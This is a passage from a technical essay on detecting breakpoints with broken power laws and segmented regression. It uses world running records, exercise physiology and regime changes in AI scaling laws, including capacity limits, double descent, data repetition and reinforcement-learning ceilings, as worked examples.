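The similarity between a broken line and a parabola can be calculated by hand. If evenly spaced points lie exactly on a parabola, the best joined broken line has its break at the midpoint of the data and removes 15/16 of the squared error left by the best straight line. If the data instead have a real corner at the midpoint, the best quadratic also removes 15/16 of that error. Only the remaining sixteenth, about 6%, can be used to distinguish a corner from a parabola. A data set can therefore easily be good enough to prove that a trend bends but far too noisy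 to show whether it bends sharply or gradually. There is also reason to suspect a breakpoint near the middle of the data, since fitting a broken line to a smooth curve would put one there.

Muggeo's main example shows the difference between these two conclusions. It uses the proportion of babies born with Down syndrome in 30 groups of mothers, grouped by age. On a log-odds scale, the fitted line is nearly flat up to age 31.1 and then rises steeply. Davies's test gives a p-value below 10⁻¹⁵, so there is no real doubt that the slope changes. But the test would also give a tiny p-value if the risk curved upwards gradually through the late twenties and thirties.

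Dependent errors can also produce a significant break without any change in the trend. If each error resembles the one before it, the points drift above the line for a while and then below it, and a broken line will follow the drift. Errors in a frontier series are unlikely to be independent, because consecutive records often come from the same few companies and build on the same methods. Hansen dealt with dependence by including the previous year's growth in the equation. Muggeo's package can fit a broken line to a time-series model that allows for dependent errors. Both approaches need enough data to estimate the dependence, which is a problem for a frontier series.

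### How precisely the data locate the break

A test can leave no doubt about a bend and the position of the break may still be very uncertain. Two lines, y = a₁ + b₁·x and y = a₂ + b₂·x, cross at

m = (a₁ − a₂)/(b₂ − b₁)

If one line is too high or too low by an amount e, the crossing point moves by

e/|b₂ − b₁|

so a small difference in slope magnifies any vertical error. Muggeo's standard error for the breakpoint has the same form: it is the standard error of the gap between the lines, divided by the change in slope.

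On logarithmic axes, e is a relative error, and a shift in m multiplies the breakpoint by exp(e/|b₂ − b₁|). The following factors were calculated by hand from this formula and are not published results.

| Error in the height of one line | Slopes differ by 0.093 (men's running) | Slopes differ by 0.05 | Slopes differ by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.65 |
| 1% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 2.7 |
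| 3% | 1.38 | 1.82 | 20 |

For the running records, a 1% error in the height of one line moves the break by about 11%, or 17 seconds. The published margin of 21 seconds on a break at 153 seconds corresponds to an error of about 1.3%. For a scaling curve whose exponent changes by only 0.01, a 1% error in the loss moves the break by a factor of 2.7 in compute, and a 3% error moves it by a factor of 20. An analyst could then be sure that the exponent had changed without knowing, to within an order of magnitude, the compute at which it changed. The formula leaves out errors in the slopes, which add to the uncertainty.

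On a date axis, the shift is measured in units of time. Suppose the doubling time of AI time horizons fell from 196 days to 131. The slope would rise from 1.86 to 2.79 doublings a year, a difference of 0.92. If one of the lines were 20% too high, which is 0.26 of a doubling, the estimated date of the change would move by 0.28 years, or about three and a half months. An error of that size could lead an analyst to attribute the change to the wrong model release.

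The usual confidence interval is the estimated breakpoint plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. In the Down syndrome data, the standard error is 0.72 years, which gives a 95% interval from about 29.7 to 32.5. The standard error shrinks to 0.55 years if the analyst assumes that the line is exactly flat before the break, so outside knowledge of one slope helps to locate the breakpoint. The method assumes that the breakpoint estimate is normally distributed. According to Muggeo's manual, this assumption is reliable only when the change in slope is clear-cut.

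In Hansen's simulations, intervals meant to contain the true breakpoint 90% of the time did so only 67% to 75% of the time, and they did worst when the change in slope was small. Hansen recommends an interval made up of every candidate m whose squared error is not significantly worse than the minimum, with the threshold for significance set by simulation. Those intervals contained the true breakpoint 87% to 91% of the time. They require little extra work, because the grid search has already computed the squared error for every candidate.

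For the debt data, the usual 90% interval would run from about 24% to 64% of GDP. Hansen's method gives 31% to 70%, but 70% was the highest level searched, so the data effectively put no upper limit on the breakpoint. In *Interval estimation for the breakpoint in segmented regression*, Muggeo (2017) tested another approach, which bases the interval on a smoothed version of the score statistic. It does somewhat better than the traditional methods, even when the fitted model is not quite correct.

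Repeated measurements at the same x would also help, because researchers could use them to estimate the size of the noise without assuming anything about the curve's shape. The method in *Inference for the break point in segmented regression* cannot give a confidence interval without them. Researchers can get them in a scaling experiment by repeating training runs, but they cannot get them in a frontier series.

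## Does the break in the records mark a real change in the body?

Physiologists can check the proposed cause of the running break directly by measuring how much energy athletes get with oxygen (aerobically) and without it (anaerobically) in efforts of different lengths. They find that the balance shifts with race time, so the break has a plausible physical cause. But the measured shift is gradual, with no switch at the fitted break, and aerobic supply equals anaerobic supply in efforts of about 79 seconds, roughly half the fitted break time. Other models of the same records put the break several minutes later, or have no break near the fitted one.

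### The case for a change in energy supply

Savaglio and Carbone found the same pattern in men and women, in running and swimming, and at every date they tested from 1919 onwards. The break comes between two and three minutes in both sports, even though a record-breaking runner has covered more than four times as far as a record-breaking swimmer by then. That makes sense if the cause depends on how long the muscles have been working.

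The mechanism proposed for the break also predates the fit. In 1920, physiologists introduced the idea of an oxygen deficit, the gap between the oxygen an effort requires and the oxygen the athlete takes in. *Fractal (power law) analysis of athletic performance* (1994) had already suggested that the interaction between aerobic and anaerobic energy supply might explain why records deviate slightly from a single power law.

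So much repetition makes chance an unlikely explanation for the bend, but it is little evidence that the bend is a sharp corner. If speed declined along a smooth curve, fitting a broken line to the same race distances would give a similar break every time. Such a curve would put the break at the midpoint of the data, and in swimming it is almost exactly there. The men's freestyle records of 1999 ran from about 22 seconds for 50 m to about 882 seconds for 1,500 m. The midpoint of that range on a logarithmic axis is 139 seconds, and the fitted break was 133 ± 33 seconds.

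The running break is better evidence, because the midpoint of the running records is about 380 seconds, far from the fitted 153. The exponents between neighbouring men's records of 1999, calculated by hand, show where the slope changes:

| Between | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 200 m and 400 m | 0.138 |
| 400 m and 800 m | 0.185 |
| 800 m and 1,000 m | 0.162 |
| 1,000 m and 1,500 m | 0.090 |
| 1,500 m and 3,000 m | 0.088 |
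| 3,000 m and 5,000 m | 0.061 |
| 5,000 m and 10,000 m | 0.056 |
| 10,000 m and marathon | 0.078 |

The largest drop in the exponent comes at 1,000 m, just before the fitted break, which favours Savaglio and Carbone. But this drop depends heavily on the 1,000 m record. If that record were 1% faster, the exponents on either side of 1,000 m would be 0.129 and 0.110, and the exponent would decline gradually from 400 m to 10,000 m. There is also a smaller drop at 3,000 m, which a fit with only one break cannot represent.

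### When does aerobic supply take over?

Newer research reviewed in *Energy system interaction and relative contribution during maximal exercise* (Gastin, 2001) suggested that all the energy systems contribute to almost every kind of exercise, and that the aerobic and anaerobic shares are equal in a maximal effort of about 75 seconds. Gastin traced the common misconception that the systems work in turn to diagrams from the 1960s and 1970s, which relied on calculations that now look questionable.

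Gastin and Suppiah (2026), in *Anaerobic and Aerobic Energy System Contribution During Maximal Exercise*, updated that estimate with 311 results from 102 studies. They fitted a smooth curve to the aerobic percentage of the energy used in an all-out effort lasting t seconds:

A(t) = 71.3·(1 − e^(−0.01345t)) + 28.7·(1 − e^(−0.00166t))

The aerobic share of energy rises with the duration of the effort, from 18% at 20 seconds to 42% at one minute, 62% at two minutes and 81% at five. The curve has no abrupt change in slope. It reaches 50% at 78.6 seconds, with a 95% confidence interval of about one second either way.

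At the fitted breaks of 133 to 170 seconds, the formula gives an aerobic share of about 65% to 71%, so aerobic supply became the larger source well before then. Scatter between studies is too small to explain the gap between the point of equal shares and the fitted breaks. Individual results typically fall within about 13 percentage points of the curve, which would put the point of equal shares anywhere from 50 to 120 seconds, still earlier than the fitted breaks.

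These percentages depend on assumptions, because nobody can directly measure the anaerobic energy of a whole body in motion. Most of the studies estimate it from the oxygen deficit. In *Energy system contribution during 200- to 1500-m running in highly trained athletes*, Spencer and Gastin (2001) measured each athlete's oxygen use at several comfortable treadmill speeds, then extended the straight line through those measurements to estimate the oxygen needed at racing speed. Each athlete then ran a simulated race, and the researchers attributed the difference between the estimated need and the measured intake to anaerobic supply. If the true relationship curves upwards at high speed, this method underestimates the anaerobic share.

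Twenty male athletes took part, each running his own event:

| Simulated race | Duration (s) | Aerobic share | Oxygen deficit (mL per kg of body weight) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 22 | 29% | 30 |
| 400 m | 49 | 43% | 41 |
| 800 m | 113 | 66% | 48 |
| 1,500 m | 235 | 84% | 47 |

The last column offers a better physiological explanation for the break than Savaglio and Carbone's. The body can supply only a limited amount of anaerobic energy in a single effort. In a short race the athlete finishes before using all of it, so a longer race uses more. The deficit stopped growing between 800 m and 1,500 m, which suggests that both groups had reached their limit. Gastin and Suppiah estimate that exhausting the anaerobic capacity takes about two to three minutes, which matches the fitted break well. But the evidence from the simulated races is thin, because different athletes ran each distance and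 only five or six ran each of the two longer events.

Even this explanation does not require a corner in the curve. Gastin and Suppiah give a deliberately crude example of an athlete with a fixed anaerobic store of 50 mL/kg, in oxygen equivalents, and an aerobic supply of 50 mL/kg per minute. Over one, two and three minutes, the anaerobic share falls from 50% to 33% to 25%. Average power over T minutes is proportional to 1 + 1/T, so its downward slope on logarithmic axes is 1/(1 + T), which equals the anaerobic share. Two unchanging energy sources can therefore produce a curve that is steep for short efforts and shallow for long ones.

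A further difficulty is that the body offers several transitions to choose from.

| Transition | When it happens |
|---|---|
| Aerobic supply becomes the larger source at that moment of a race | 15–30 seconds after the start |
| Aerobic and anaerobic supply contribute equally to the whole effort | Efforts of about 79 seconds |
| The athlete has time to exhaust the anaerobic capacity | Efforts of about 2–3 minutes |
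| The athlete can no longer hold the speed that needs maximal oxygen uptake | After about 6 minutes |

Spencer and Gastin measured the earliest of these transitions in the 400, 800 and 1,500 m. Emig and Adam cite the six-minute figure, an average of 5.92 ± 1.02 minutes from laboratory tests. The candidates range from 15 seconds to six minutes, so an analyst could match almost any breakpoint to a physiological transition. A match is convincing only if the analyst names the transition before seeing where the break falls. Savaglio and Carbone named the switch from anaerobic to aerobic metabolism, but its measured time is too early to match the break.

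### The same records with a later corner

In *A minimal power model for human running performance*, Mulligan, Adam and Emig connected speed to energy use in a different way. Let P(T) be the highest average power a runner can sustain for a time T. They imagined a runner who, at every moment of a race, produces the highest power sustainable for the time remaining. Such a runner would speed up towards the finish and would need extra energy, E(T), to compensate for fatigue. Balancing the energy over the whole race gives

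T·P(T) + E(T) = ∫₀ᵀ P(s) ds

Differentiating both sides leaves T·P′(T) = −E′(T). If the extra energy grows at a constant rate, sustainable power falls in a straight line against the logarithm of time. Running speed is roughly proportional to power, so the model predicts

v = v_m·(1 − γ_s·ln(T/t_c)) for T up to t_c

v = v_m·(1 − γ_l·ln(T/t_c)) for T beyond t_c

Here t_c is the crossover time, v_m is the speed a runner can hold for exactly that long, and the two γ values set how fast speed declines on each side of t_c. Like the broken power law, the model has four constants.

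In this equation, the slope of P changes abruptly at t_c only because Mulligan and his co-authors assumed that the rate of fatigue does so too. If E′ changed gradually, P would bend gradually. They acknowledge that the sharp crossover is an oversimplification.

For the men's records of 2000, the fitted crossover is 5.50 minutes, or 330 seconds, and the average error in predicted times is 0.21%. The records from 1,000 m to 10,000 m and in the marathon are the same ones that gave a break at 153 seconds when fitted with a broken power law. Most of the difference arises because the minimal power model uses logarithmic segments and Mulligan and colleagues included no race shorter than 1,000 m. Their short segment therefore begins close to the earlier break, and the fitted crossover falls at the smaller change in slope near 3,000 m instead.

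When extended to the short races left out of the fit, the formula gives speeds that are too low by about 2% at the duration of the 800 m record (101 seconds), 10% at that of the 400 m and 14% at that of the 200 m. The later corner therefore doesn't replace the earlier bend. Fitting the records from 200 m to the marathon takes at least two bends, or one long curve.

Emig and Adam applied the same model to men's records for every year since 1918, using track races from 1,000 m to 10,000 m. The average error was between 0.1% and 0.4% for most of the century and fell to 0.04% by 2023. The crossover time has settled at just under six minutes for men and about 5.5 minutes for women, close to the laboratory average for how long a runner can hold maximal oxygen uptake. Emig and Adam argue that the older broken power law put the crossover too early to agree with such measurements, though Savaglio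 and Carbone proposed a different transition.

Emig and Adam's own crossover has the same weakness as the 153-second break. It lies between the 2,000 m and 3,000 m record times, with no record distance in between. As the records improved, the estimated crossover time fell, roughly following the average of those two times. A crossover that depends on the body might do this, but so might a fit whose corner always falls in the same gap. Emig and Adam warn that they cannot locate the crossover more precisely without races at intermediate distances.

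### Models without a corner at the break

Critical-speed models treat the runner as having a speed that is sustainable indefinitely, plus a fixed reserve. If CS is the critical speed and R is the reserve, expressed as a distance, then

v = CS + R/t

This is a hyperbola, and multiplying by t turns it into a straight line, d = CS·t + R. The physiologist A. V. Hill used the same form for power in 1925. The curve has only two constants, and on logarithmic axes it becomes smoothly less steep as the reserve is spread over a longer time.

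Girardi, Gattoni and colleagues (2022), in *Performance prediction, pacing profile and running pattern of elite 1‑h track running*, tested the critical speed model on nine elite men who had raced for one hour on the track. They fitted it to each man's personal bests at other distances to predict how far he would run in the hour. The estimated constants depended strongly on which races they used. With races from 3,000 m to 10,000 m, the average critical speed was 5.91 m/s and the reserve was 292 m. Adding the half marathon and marathon changed these to 5.31 m/s and 1,284 m. Constants meant to describe the athlete should not change this much when the analyst adds two races.

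The average constants for the eight men who had also raced 3,000 m imply these distances for the hour, against an actual average of 20,778 m:

| Races used for the fit | Hyperbola | Single power law |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m to 10,000 m | about 21,600 m | about 21,100 m |
| 3,000 m to marathon | about 20,400 m | about 20,800 m |

Girardi and colleagues found that the power law's predictions did not differ significantly from the actual distances, whichever races they used in the fit. The hyperbola predicted well only when the half marathon was the longest race in the fit. A single power law with no breakpoint is therefore adequate for these athletes in efforts longer than about seven minutes. The hyperbola fails at long durations because it levels off at the critical speed. With the constants from the shorter races, its exponent would be below 0.01 at marathon duration, while the records still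 decline with an exponent of 0.078 between 10,000 m and the marathon.

A more detailed energy model avoids that problem. Péronnet and Thibault (1989), in *Mathematical analysis of running performance and world running records*, wrote average power over a race of T seconds as

P = (S/T)·(1 − e^(−T/k₂)) + (1/T)·∫₀ᵀ [BMR + B·(1 − e^(−t/k₁))] dt

S is the anaerobic energy available, BMR is the power the body uses at rest, and B is the additional aerobic power it can reach. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how quickly the two supplies respond, and k₁ is 30 seconds. For races up to seven minutes, S and B are fixed and every term is smooth. Beyond seven minutes, S and B change with the logarithm of race time to allow for declining endurance.

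Péronnet and Thibault's model covers distances from 60 m to the marathon, and in 2018 Mulligan and colleagues considered it the most effective available for reproducing world records. It has a preset changeover at 420 seconds but none at 153 seconds, where the records bend. That bend can come from a gradual shift between two energy supplies that are both active from the start.

### A break that no athlete has

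In November 1999, the records on either side of the break belonged to different runners, Noah Ngeny at 1,000 m and Hicham El Guerrouj at 1,500 m. A change in slope between those events might reflect either a change within a runner's body or a difference between the two runners.

The records could show a break even if every athlete followed a single power law, provided sprinters slow down faster than distance runners as races get longer. The record at each duration is the best speed anyone achieves. On logarithmic axes, each athlete is a straight line and the record curve follows whichever line is highest. A sprinter with an exponent of 0.165 and a distance runner with an exponent of 0.072, equally fast over 153 seconds, would together reproduce the broken power law of 1999 exactly. Many specialists in between would add more corners, which would merge into a smooth curve.

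A frontier series of AI scores has the same structure. If a company whose models improve quickly overtakes one whose models improve slowly, the series bends upwards even though neither company changed pace.

Individual athletes do seem to show a bend. Mulligan and colleagues fitted their model to the personal bests of 18 leading British marathon runners, nine men and nine women, over seven distances from 800 m upwards. For every runner, speed declined faster before the crossover than after it, but the crossover times ranged from 3.85 to 23.84 minutes. For one man, the two rates of decline were 0.0572 and 0.0562, so there was almost no bend to locate, and his fitted crossover of 8.44 minutes means very little.

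These fits are also too flexible to test for a sharp break. For five of the 18 runners, only the 800 m and 1,500 m races fell before the crossover, so the short segment could pass through both points and the model matched both times almost perfectly. The data also could not have revealed a break at two and a half minutes, because most of the runners had only one race shorter than that.

Blythe and Király (2016), in *Prediction and Quantification of Individual Athletic Performance of Runners*, used a far larger database of British results. They modelled the logarithm of a runner's time over distance d as

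ln t = λ₁·f₁(d) + λ₂·f₂(d) + λ₃·f₃(d)

The three curves f are the same for everyone, and each runner has three personal numbers λ. Statisticians call this a low-rank model because a few shared patterns account for a large table of results. The main component behaves like a power law whose exponent varies from runner to runner, and the other two adjust for different kinds of specialist. Blythe and Király proposed that these differences could also account for the broken power law in the world records. Their model doesn't need a breakpoint, but it doesn't test whether one exists, because it estimates the shared curves only at standard race distances.

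### The lactate threshold

Exercise physiologists had a similar argument in the 1980s about lactate, a substance that muscles release when they break down carbohydrate without oxygen. During a test of steadily increasing effort, lactate in the blood rises slowly at first and then much faster. The lactate threshold is the level of effort at which the faster rise is supposed to begin.

In *Improved detection of lactate threshold during exercise using a log-log transformation*, Beaver, Wasserman and Whipp (1985) plotted lactate against oxygen uptake on logarithmic axes, fitted two straight lines, and took the point where they cross as the threshold. This is a broken power law, with oxygen uptake in place of race time. Hughson, Weisiger and Swanson (1987) replied in *Blood lactate concentration increases as a continuous function in progressive exercise* that a constant plus an exponential, which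 has no threshold, describes the rise better.

An invented example shows why the logarithmic plot could not establish whether the change was real. Let lactate be 1 + 0.05·e^(1.2V), where V is oxygen uptake in litres per minute. On logarithmic axes, the average slope of this curve is 0.4 between 1 and 2 litres, 1.5 between 2 and 3, and 3.2 between 3 and 4. Two straight lines would fit a handful of noisy measurements from it quite well and would cross at a definite oxygen uptake, although the curve has no break there.

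Threshold pace remains useful for training because coaches can define it without a breakpoint, often as the speed a runner can hold for about an hour. Mulligan and colleagues estimated from the world records that this pace uses about 87% of the available aerobic power for men and 90% for women.

### Measuring the cause in individual runners

Unlike world records, laboratory tests can follow the same person across efforts of different lengths. Medbø and co-workers had 11 runners run on a treadmill at speeds chosen to exhaust them after different times, up to about five minutes. Mulligan and colleagues used these data and found that, for the runners with the highest and lowest oxygen demand, a single logarithmic curve fitted well over the whole range, including the two to three minutes where the break in the records appears. They judged the fit by eye and did not compare it with that of a broken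 curve, so they could have missed a small break.

Oxygen measurements can also count against a proposed cause, because they show how much each energy supply contributes at a given duration, which race times do not. From the records alone, 153 seconds would still be a reasonable estimate of when aerobic supply takes over.

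## Which regime changes in AI scaling are known from controlled experiments?

AI researchers control how each model is trained, so they can test what causes a regime change more directly than sports scientists, who cannot switch off a runner's anaerobic energy supply to see whether the break in the records disappears. Work on AI models has identified several real regime changes that can be used to test a detection method, although few of them produce a sharp corner.

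Some regime changes appear within a single training run, where the horizontal axis is the number of steps or the compute used so far. Others appear only across separate runs, where each point is the final result of a different model. Even if every run has a break, the curve across runs may not have one.

| What changes | Horizontal axis | Points come from | Status of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
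| The model starts to beat guessing | Training examples | Separate runs | Named after the fit |
| A model of fixed size runs out of capacity | Training examples | Separate runs | Predicted, then measured |
| The model can only just fit every example | Examples or parameters | Separate runs | Derived exactly for linear regression |
| Training data start to repeat | Amount of text processed | Either | Cause known, formula fitted afterwards |
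| Gains on some examples cancel gains on others | Training steps | One run | Proposed after the fit |
| A different source of error becomes the largest | Training steps | One run | Derived for a simplified model |
| Reinforcement learning nears its ceiling | Compute | One run | Fitted first, derived afterwards |

### From guessing to learning

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained image classifiers on subsets of ImageNet, a set of labelled pictures in 1,000 categories. With fewer than about 25 images per category, the models did no better than chance. Their loss stayed near 6.9, the natural logarithm of 1,000, and their first guess was wrong about 99.9% of the time. With more images, the error rate of their first guesses fell as a power law with an exponent of 0.31.

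They divided learning curves into a small-data region, a power-law region and an irreducible-error region, where more data no longer reduces error. They reached the irreducible-error region only in toy problems. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) later proved for a simplified task that measurement noise sets such a limit on error.

The small-data plateau is well supported independently of the curve's shape, because researchers can calculate the score for random guessing in advance. Where the plateau ends depends partly on the training settings. Hestness and colleagues found that badly chosen settings could keep a model at the guessing level even when it had enough data to learn. They also roughly doubled the data at each step, which is too coarse to show how sharp the change is.

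### Models that run out of capacity

The same researchers trained speech-recognition models of several sizes on growing amounts of audio. A model with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. The larger model had about 3.5 times as many parameters and plateaued at about five times as much audio. In translation, choosing the best model size for each amount of data gave a longer power-law region than keeping the size fixed. Both results suggest that limited model capacity caused the levelling off.

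Theory had already predicted that the error of a fixed-size model would level off to a constant. This regime change is real, but a smooth curve describes it well. In translation, a power law plus a constant fitted the error of such models to within 0.6%.

Bahri, Dyer and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out how fast the loss should fall on each side of the change. Suppose a model has far more parameters than training examples, so the amount of data limits its performance. If D examples lie on a smooth surface with k dimensions, the gaps between them are proportional in size to D^(−1/k). The model has to fill in those gaps, and its error shrinks as they do. For smooth functions, the theory typically gives an exponent of 4/k, or 0.2 for a surface with 20 dimensions. Bahri and colleagues call this resolution-limited scaling. They tested it on artificial data whose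 dimension they controlled, and the exponents closely matched 4/k. The match was less clear on standard image collections.

When a model of fixed size has plenty of data, its loss approaches a limit set by that size. The remaining gap comes from which examples happen to be in the training set. The variance of the resulting error is proportional to 1/D, where D is the number of training examples, so the gap shrinks with an exponent of 1. This is called variance-limited scaling, and its exponent should be the same for any sufficiently smooth training procedure. Bahri and colleagues trained networks with about 1,000 parameters on much larger data sets and measured exponents close to 1 across several architectures and kinds of data.

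These results imply that one change can look like a slowdown in the raw loss and an acceleration in the gap between the loss and its limit. As data grow for a fixed model, the raw loss flattens towards the limit, while the exponent with which the gap falls rises, for example from 0.2 to 1. Bahri and colleagues measured the two kinds of scaling in separate experiments, so their tests on deep networks don't show how sharp the transition between them is.

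*Scaling and renormalization in high-dimensional regression* (2024) objects to calling resolution-limited and variance-limited scaling different regimes. At any moment, increasing the scarce resource gives a resolution-limited exponent and increasing the plentiful one gives a variance-limited exponent, so the exponent an analyst sees depends on what the horizontal axis measures.

### Double descent

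In double descent, test error falls, rises and then falls again as the amount of data or the size of the model grows. The peak comes where the model has just enough capacity to fit every training example exactly.

Linear regression gives a case that can be calculated by hand. Take P independent, normally distributed inputs and D examples. Let s² be the variance of the noise and q the sum of the squared true coefficients. If many solutions fit the data equally well, choose the one with the smallest coefficients. The expected error on new data, beyond the unavoidable noise, is then

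q·(1 − D/P) + s²·D/(P − D − 1) for D below P − 1

s²·P/(D − P − 1) for D above P + 1

With P = 100, s² = 1 and q = 4, the error is:

| Examples | Expected extra error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 3.7 |
| 50 | 3.0 |
| 90 | 10.4 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 150 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

Near 100 examples, matching all the data, including the noise, requires very large coefficients, which predict badly. With 1,000 examples, most of the noise averages out. Doubling P would move the peak to about 200 examples, so a researcher can choose where the change will occur before collecting any data.

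The shape also makes forecasting harder. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, point out that if the data stop while error is rising, a broken power law fitted to them will predict that error keeps rising forever. In practice, the curve usually turns down again.

### Repeated data

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A developer who runs out of fresh text can make further passes over the same tokens, but each pass teaches the model less. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) uses a formula by Muennighoff and co-workers for this loss of value. With U unique tokens and E passes, training is worth

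U·(1 + R·(1 − e^(−(E − 1)/R)))

fresh tokens, where R sets how quickly repeats lose their value. However many passes the developer makes, the total stays below U·(1 + R).

The table uses R = 15 as an example. The last column gives the slope of the loss curve as a share of its slope with fresh data. Both are slopes on logarithmic axes with the loss floor subtracted.

| Passes | Worth this many fresh passes | Share of the slope remaining |
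|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 88% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 56% |
| 60 | 15.7 | 7% |

The regime change begins with the second pass over the training data, and the developer knows exactly when that happens. But the curve bends gradually over dozens of passes, so a segmented regression would probably put the breakpoint much too late.

The evidence for the cause comes from comparing repeated data with fresh data. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), earlier experiments found that a few passes over the same data reduce loss almost as much as training on an equal number of fresh tokens, but the benefit of further passes drops sharply. In the paper's own experiments, which trained models on long worked solutions, repetition stopped helping when a model could predict almost every token of those solutions correctly. Researchers can therefore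 use accuracy on the training tokens as a sign of the change, measured separately from test performance.

### The early slowdown within a training run

Mircea, Chakraborty and colleagues (*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws*, 2025) found the closest match to a broken power law within a single training run. They plotted loss against training step on logarithmic axes for six language models of their own and two public ones. In every run, the loss fell steeply at first, and then its decline slowed abruptly between about 3,700 and 6,000 steps. They measured the change by fitting a smoothly broken power law with one break, using the form from Caballero and colleagues.

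| Parameters | Step at the break | Loss at the break | Exponent after the break | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,900 | 4.05 | 0.013 | 3.88 |
| 144 million | 6,000 | 3.25 | 0.023 | 2.99 |
| 472 million | 4,600 | 3.16 | 0.035 | 2.80 |
| 7 billion | 4,600 | 2.64 | 0.053 | 2.03 |

Their explanation is that the model reaches a point where improving its predictions for some tokens makes others worse. Let Δᵢ be the change in loss on token i over a stretch of training. They measured the cancellation as

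K = 1 − |ΣΔᵢ| / Σ|Δᵢ|

which is 0 if every token's loss moves in the same direction and close to 1 if the changes nearly cancel. The overall change in loss is then the average size of the individual changes multiplied by 1 − K. During the slowdown, K rose from about 0.5 to 0.95, which cuts progress by a factor of ten. The average size of the changes fell from 0.75 to 0.5, which cuts it by only 1.5.

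This calculation shows that cancellation accounts for most of the slowdown, but not what causes the cancellation. Mircea and colleagues trace it to gradients, the directions in which the parameters would have to move to reduce the loss on each token. These gradients became more opposed as the slowdown set in, though they were already strongly opposed at the start of training. Future work still needs to test whether reducing the opposition directly weakens the break.

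The position of the break also seems to depend partly on training settings. The break came later in the 7-billion-parameter model than in a 1-billion-parameter model from the same family. Mircea and colleagues attribute this to a longer warm-up, the opening phase in which the training steps gradually get larger.

Every training run has a break at a few thousand steps, but the curve of final loss against model size flattens gradually, without a break. A hand calculation from the final losses of the paper's six models shows the exponent between neighbouring sizes falling from 0.14 to 0.10, 0.09, 0.06 and 0.05 as size increases.

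### Solvable models of training

Paquette, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *4+3 Phases of Compute-Optimal Neural Scaling Laws*, studied a model simple enough to analyse mathematically. It is a linear model with P parameters, each of which receives a random mixture of the input features. One constant, α, sets how quickly the features get weaker down the list, and another, β, sets how quickly they become less relevant to the answer. After r training steps, leaving out constant multipliers, the loss is

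r^(−σ₁) + P^(−τ₁) + P^(−τ₂)·r^(−σ₂) + r^(−σ₃)

The first term comes from features that the model represents without distortion, and the second is the lowest loss that a model of its size can reach. The third comes from features that the random mixing has distorted, which the model learns slowly. The last is noise from training on a few examples at a time. The exponents σ and τ follow from α and β.

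Paquette and colleagues found four main phases, which differ in which terms control the loss. Each phase corresponds to a region of α and β values, so a change in the data or the task could move a model between phases, but extra compute alone does not. Within a single run, however, the largest term can change, which bends the curve.

For α = 1 and β = 0.7, the clean features give an exponent of 1.2 and the distorted ones 0.5. The two terms are equal when r is about P^1.43, so larger models reach the bend later. The slope at any point is an average of the two exponents, weighted by the size of each term. The weight on the first term falls from 90% to 10% as the ratio of the terms changes by a factor of 81. This takes 81^(1/0.7), or about 530, times as many steps, so the bend covers nearly three orders of magnitude even with an exact theory of what changes.

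If researchers choose the best model size for each compute budget, the theory predicts a single power law within each phase once the models are large enough. In one test, the measured exponent was 0.648, compared with a predicted 0.643. But the exponents were still drifting at a compute budget of one day on an A100 GPU. A change of slope in a small experiment could therefore be only a slow approach to the final slope.

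Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026), in *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, fitted a similar sum to real language models with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters. They modeled loss as a + b·C^(−c) + e·C^(−f), where C is compute. They call this a broken power law, although none of its constants is a breakpoint. They used it to compare training methods. Unlike the terms in the solvable model, the second power law has no separately measured cause.

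### Reinforcement learning and repeated attempts

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems and training makes its successful answers more likely. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured the share of correct answers on 1,000 held-out mathematics problems as training continued. They fitted an S-curve:

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

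R₀ is the starting pass rate, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and B sets the steepness. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour), and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000. They left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours to make the fits more stable. They estimated the uncertainty in the ceiling at about 0.02 from three repeat runs.

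The curve can level off without any abrupt change in the training process. Problems that the model always solves or always fails provide no training signal in this method, so the supply of useful problems may shrink. The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. More precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61 in one comparison, though it made little difference in the finished recipe. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling.

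Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the S-curve with a straight line in the logarithm of compute, which has no ceiling. They fitted both to the first 200 steps of two runs, then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Cheng and colleagues also derived both formulas as local approximations to the same simplified model of training, so their theory doesn't favour either one over a short range.

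Their results also cover compute spent after training, when a model makes several attempts at each problem. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 0.01, this is 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and almost 100% after 1,000. The curve flattens as it nears 100%, even though the model doesn't change.

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower this curve. On most of the mathematics tests, it raised the success rate for one attempt but lowered it for 1,024 attempts. An analyst who looked at only one number of attempts could miss this reversal. On a planning task called BoxNet, where the original model rarely succeeded, training on mathematics raised the success rate from 3.8% to 9.9% for one attempt and from 34% to 51% for 1,024.

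### Which changes matter to a forecaster

Capacity limits and double descent are the best test cases for a detection method, because researchers can choose where the change occurs and check whether the method finds it. They matter less for forecasting the best models as long as developers increase size and data together. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) makes this point about variance-limited scaling, and adds that this kind of scaling could become relevant if data runs short. The declining value of repeated text would then matter too.

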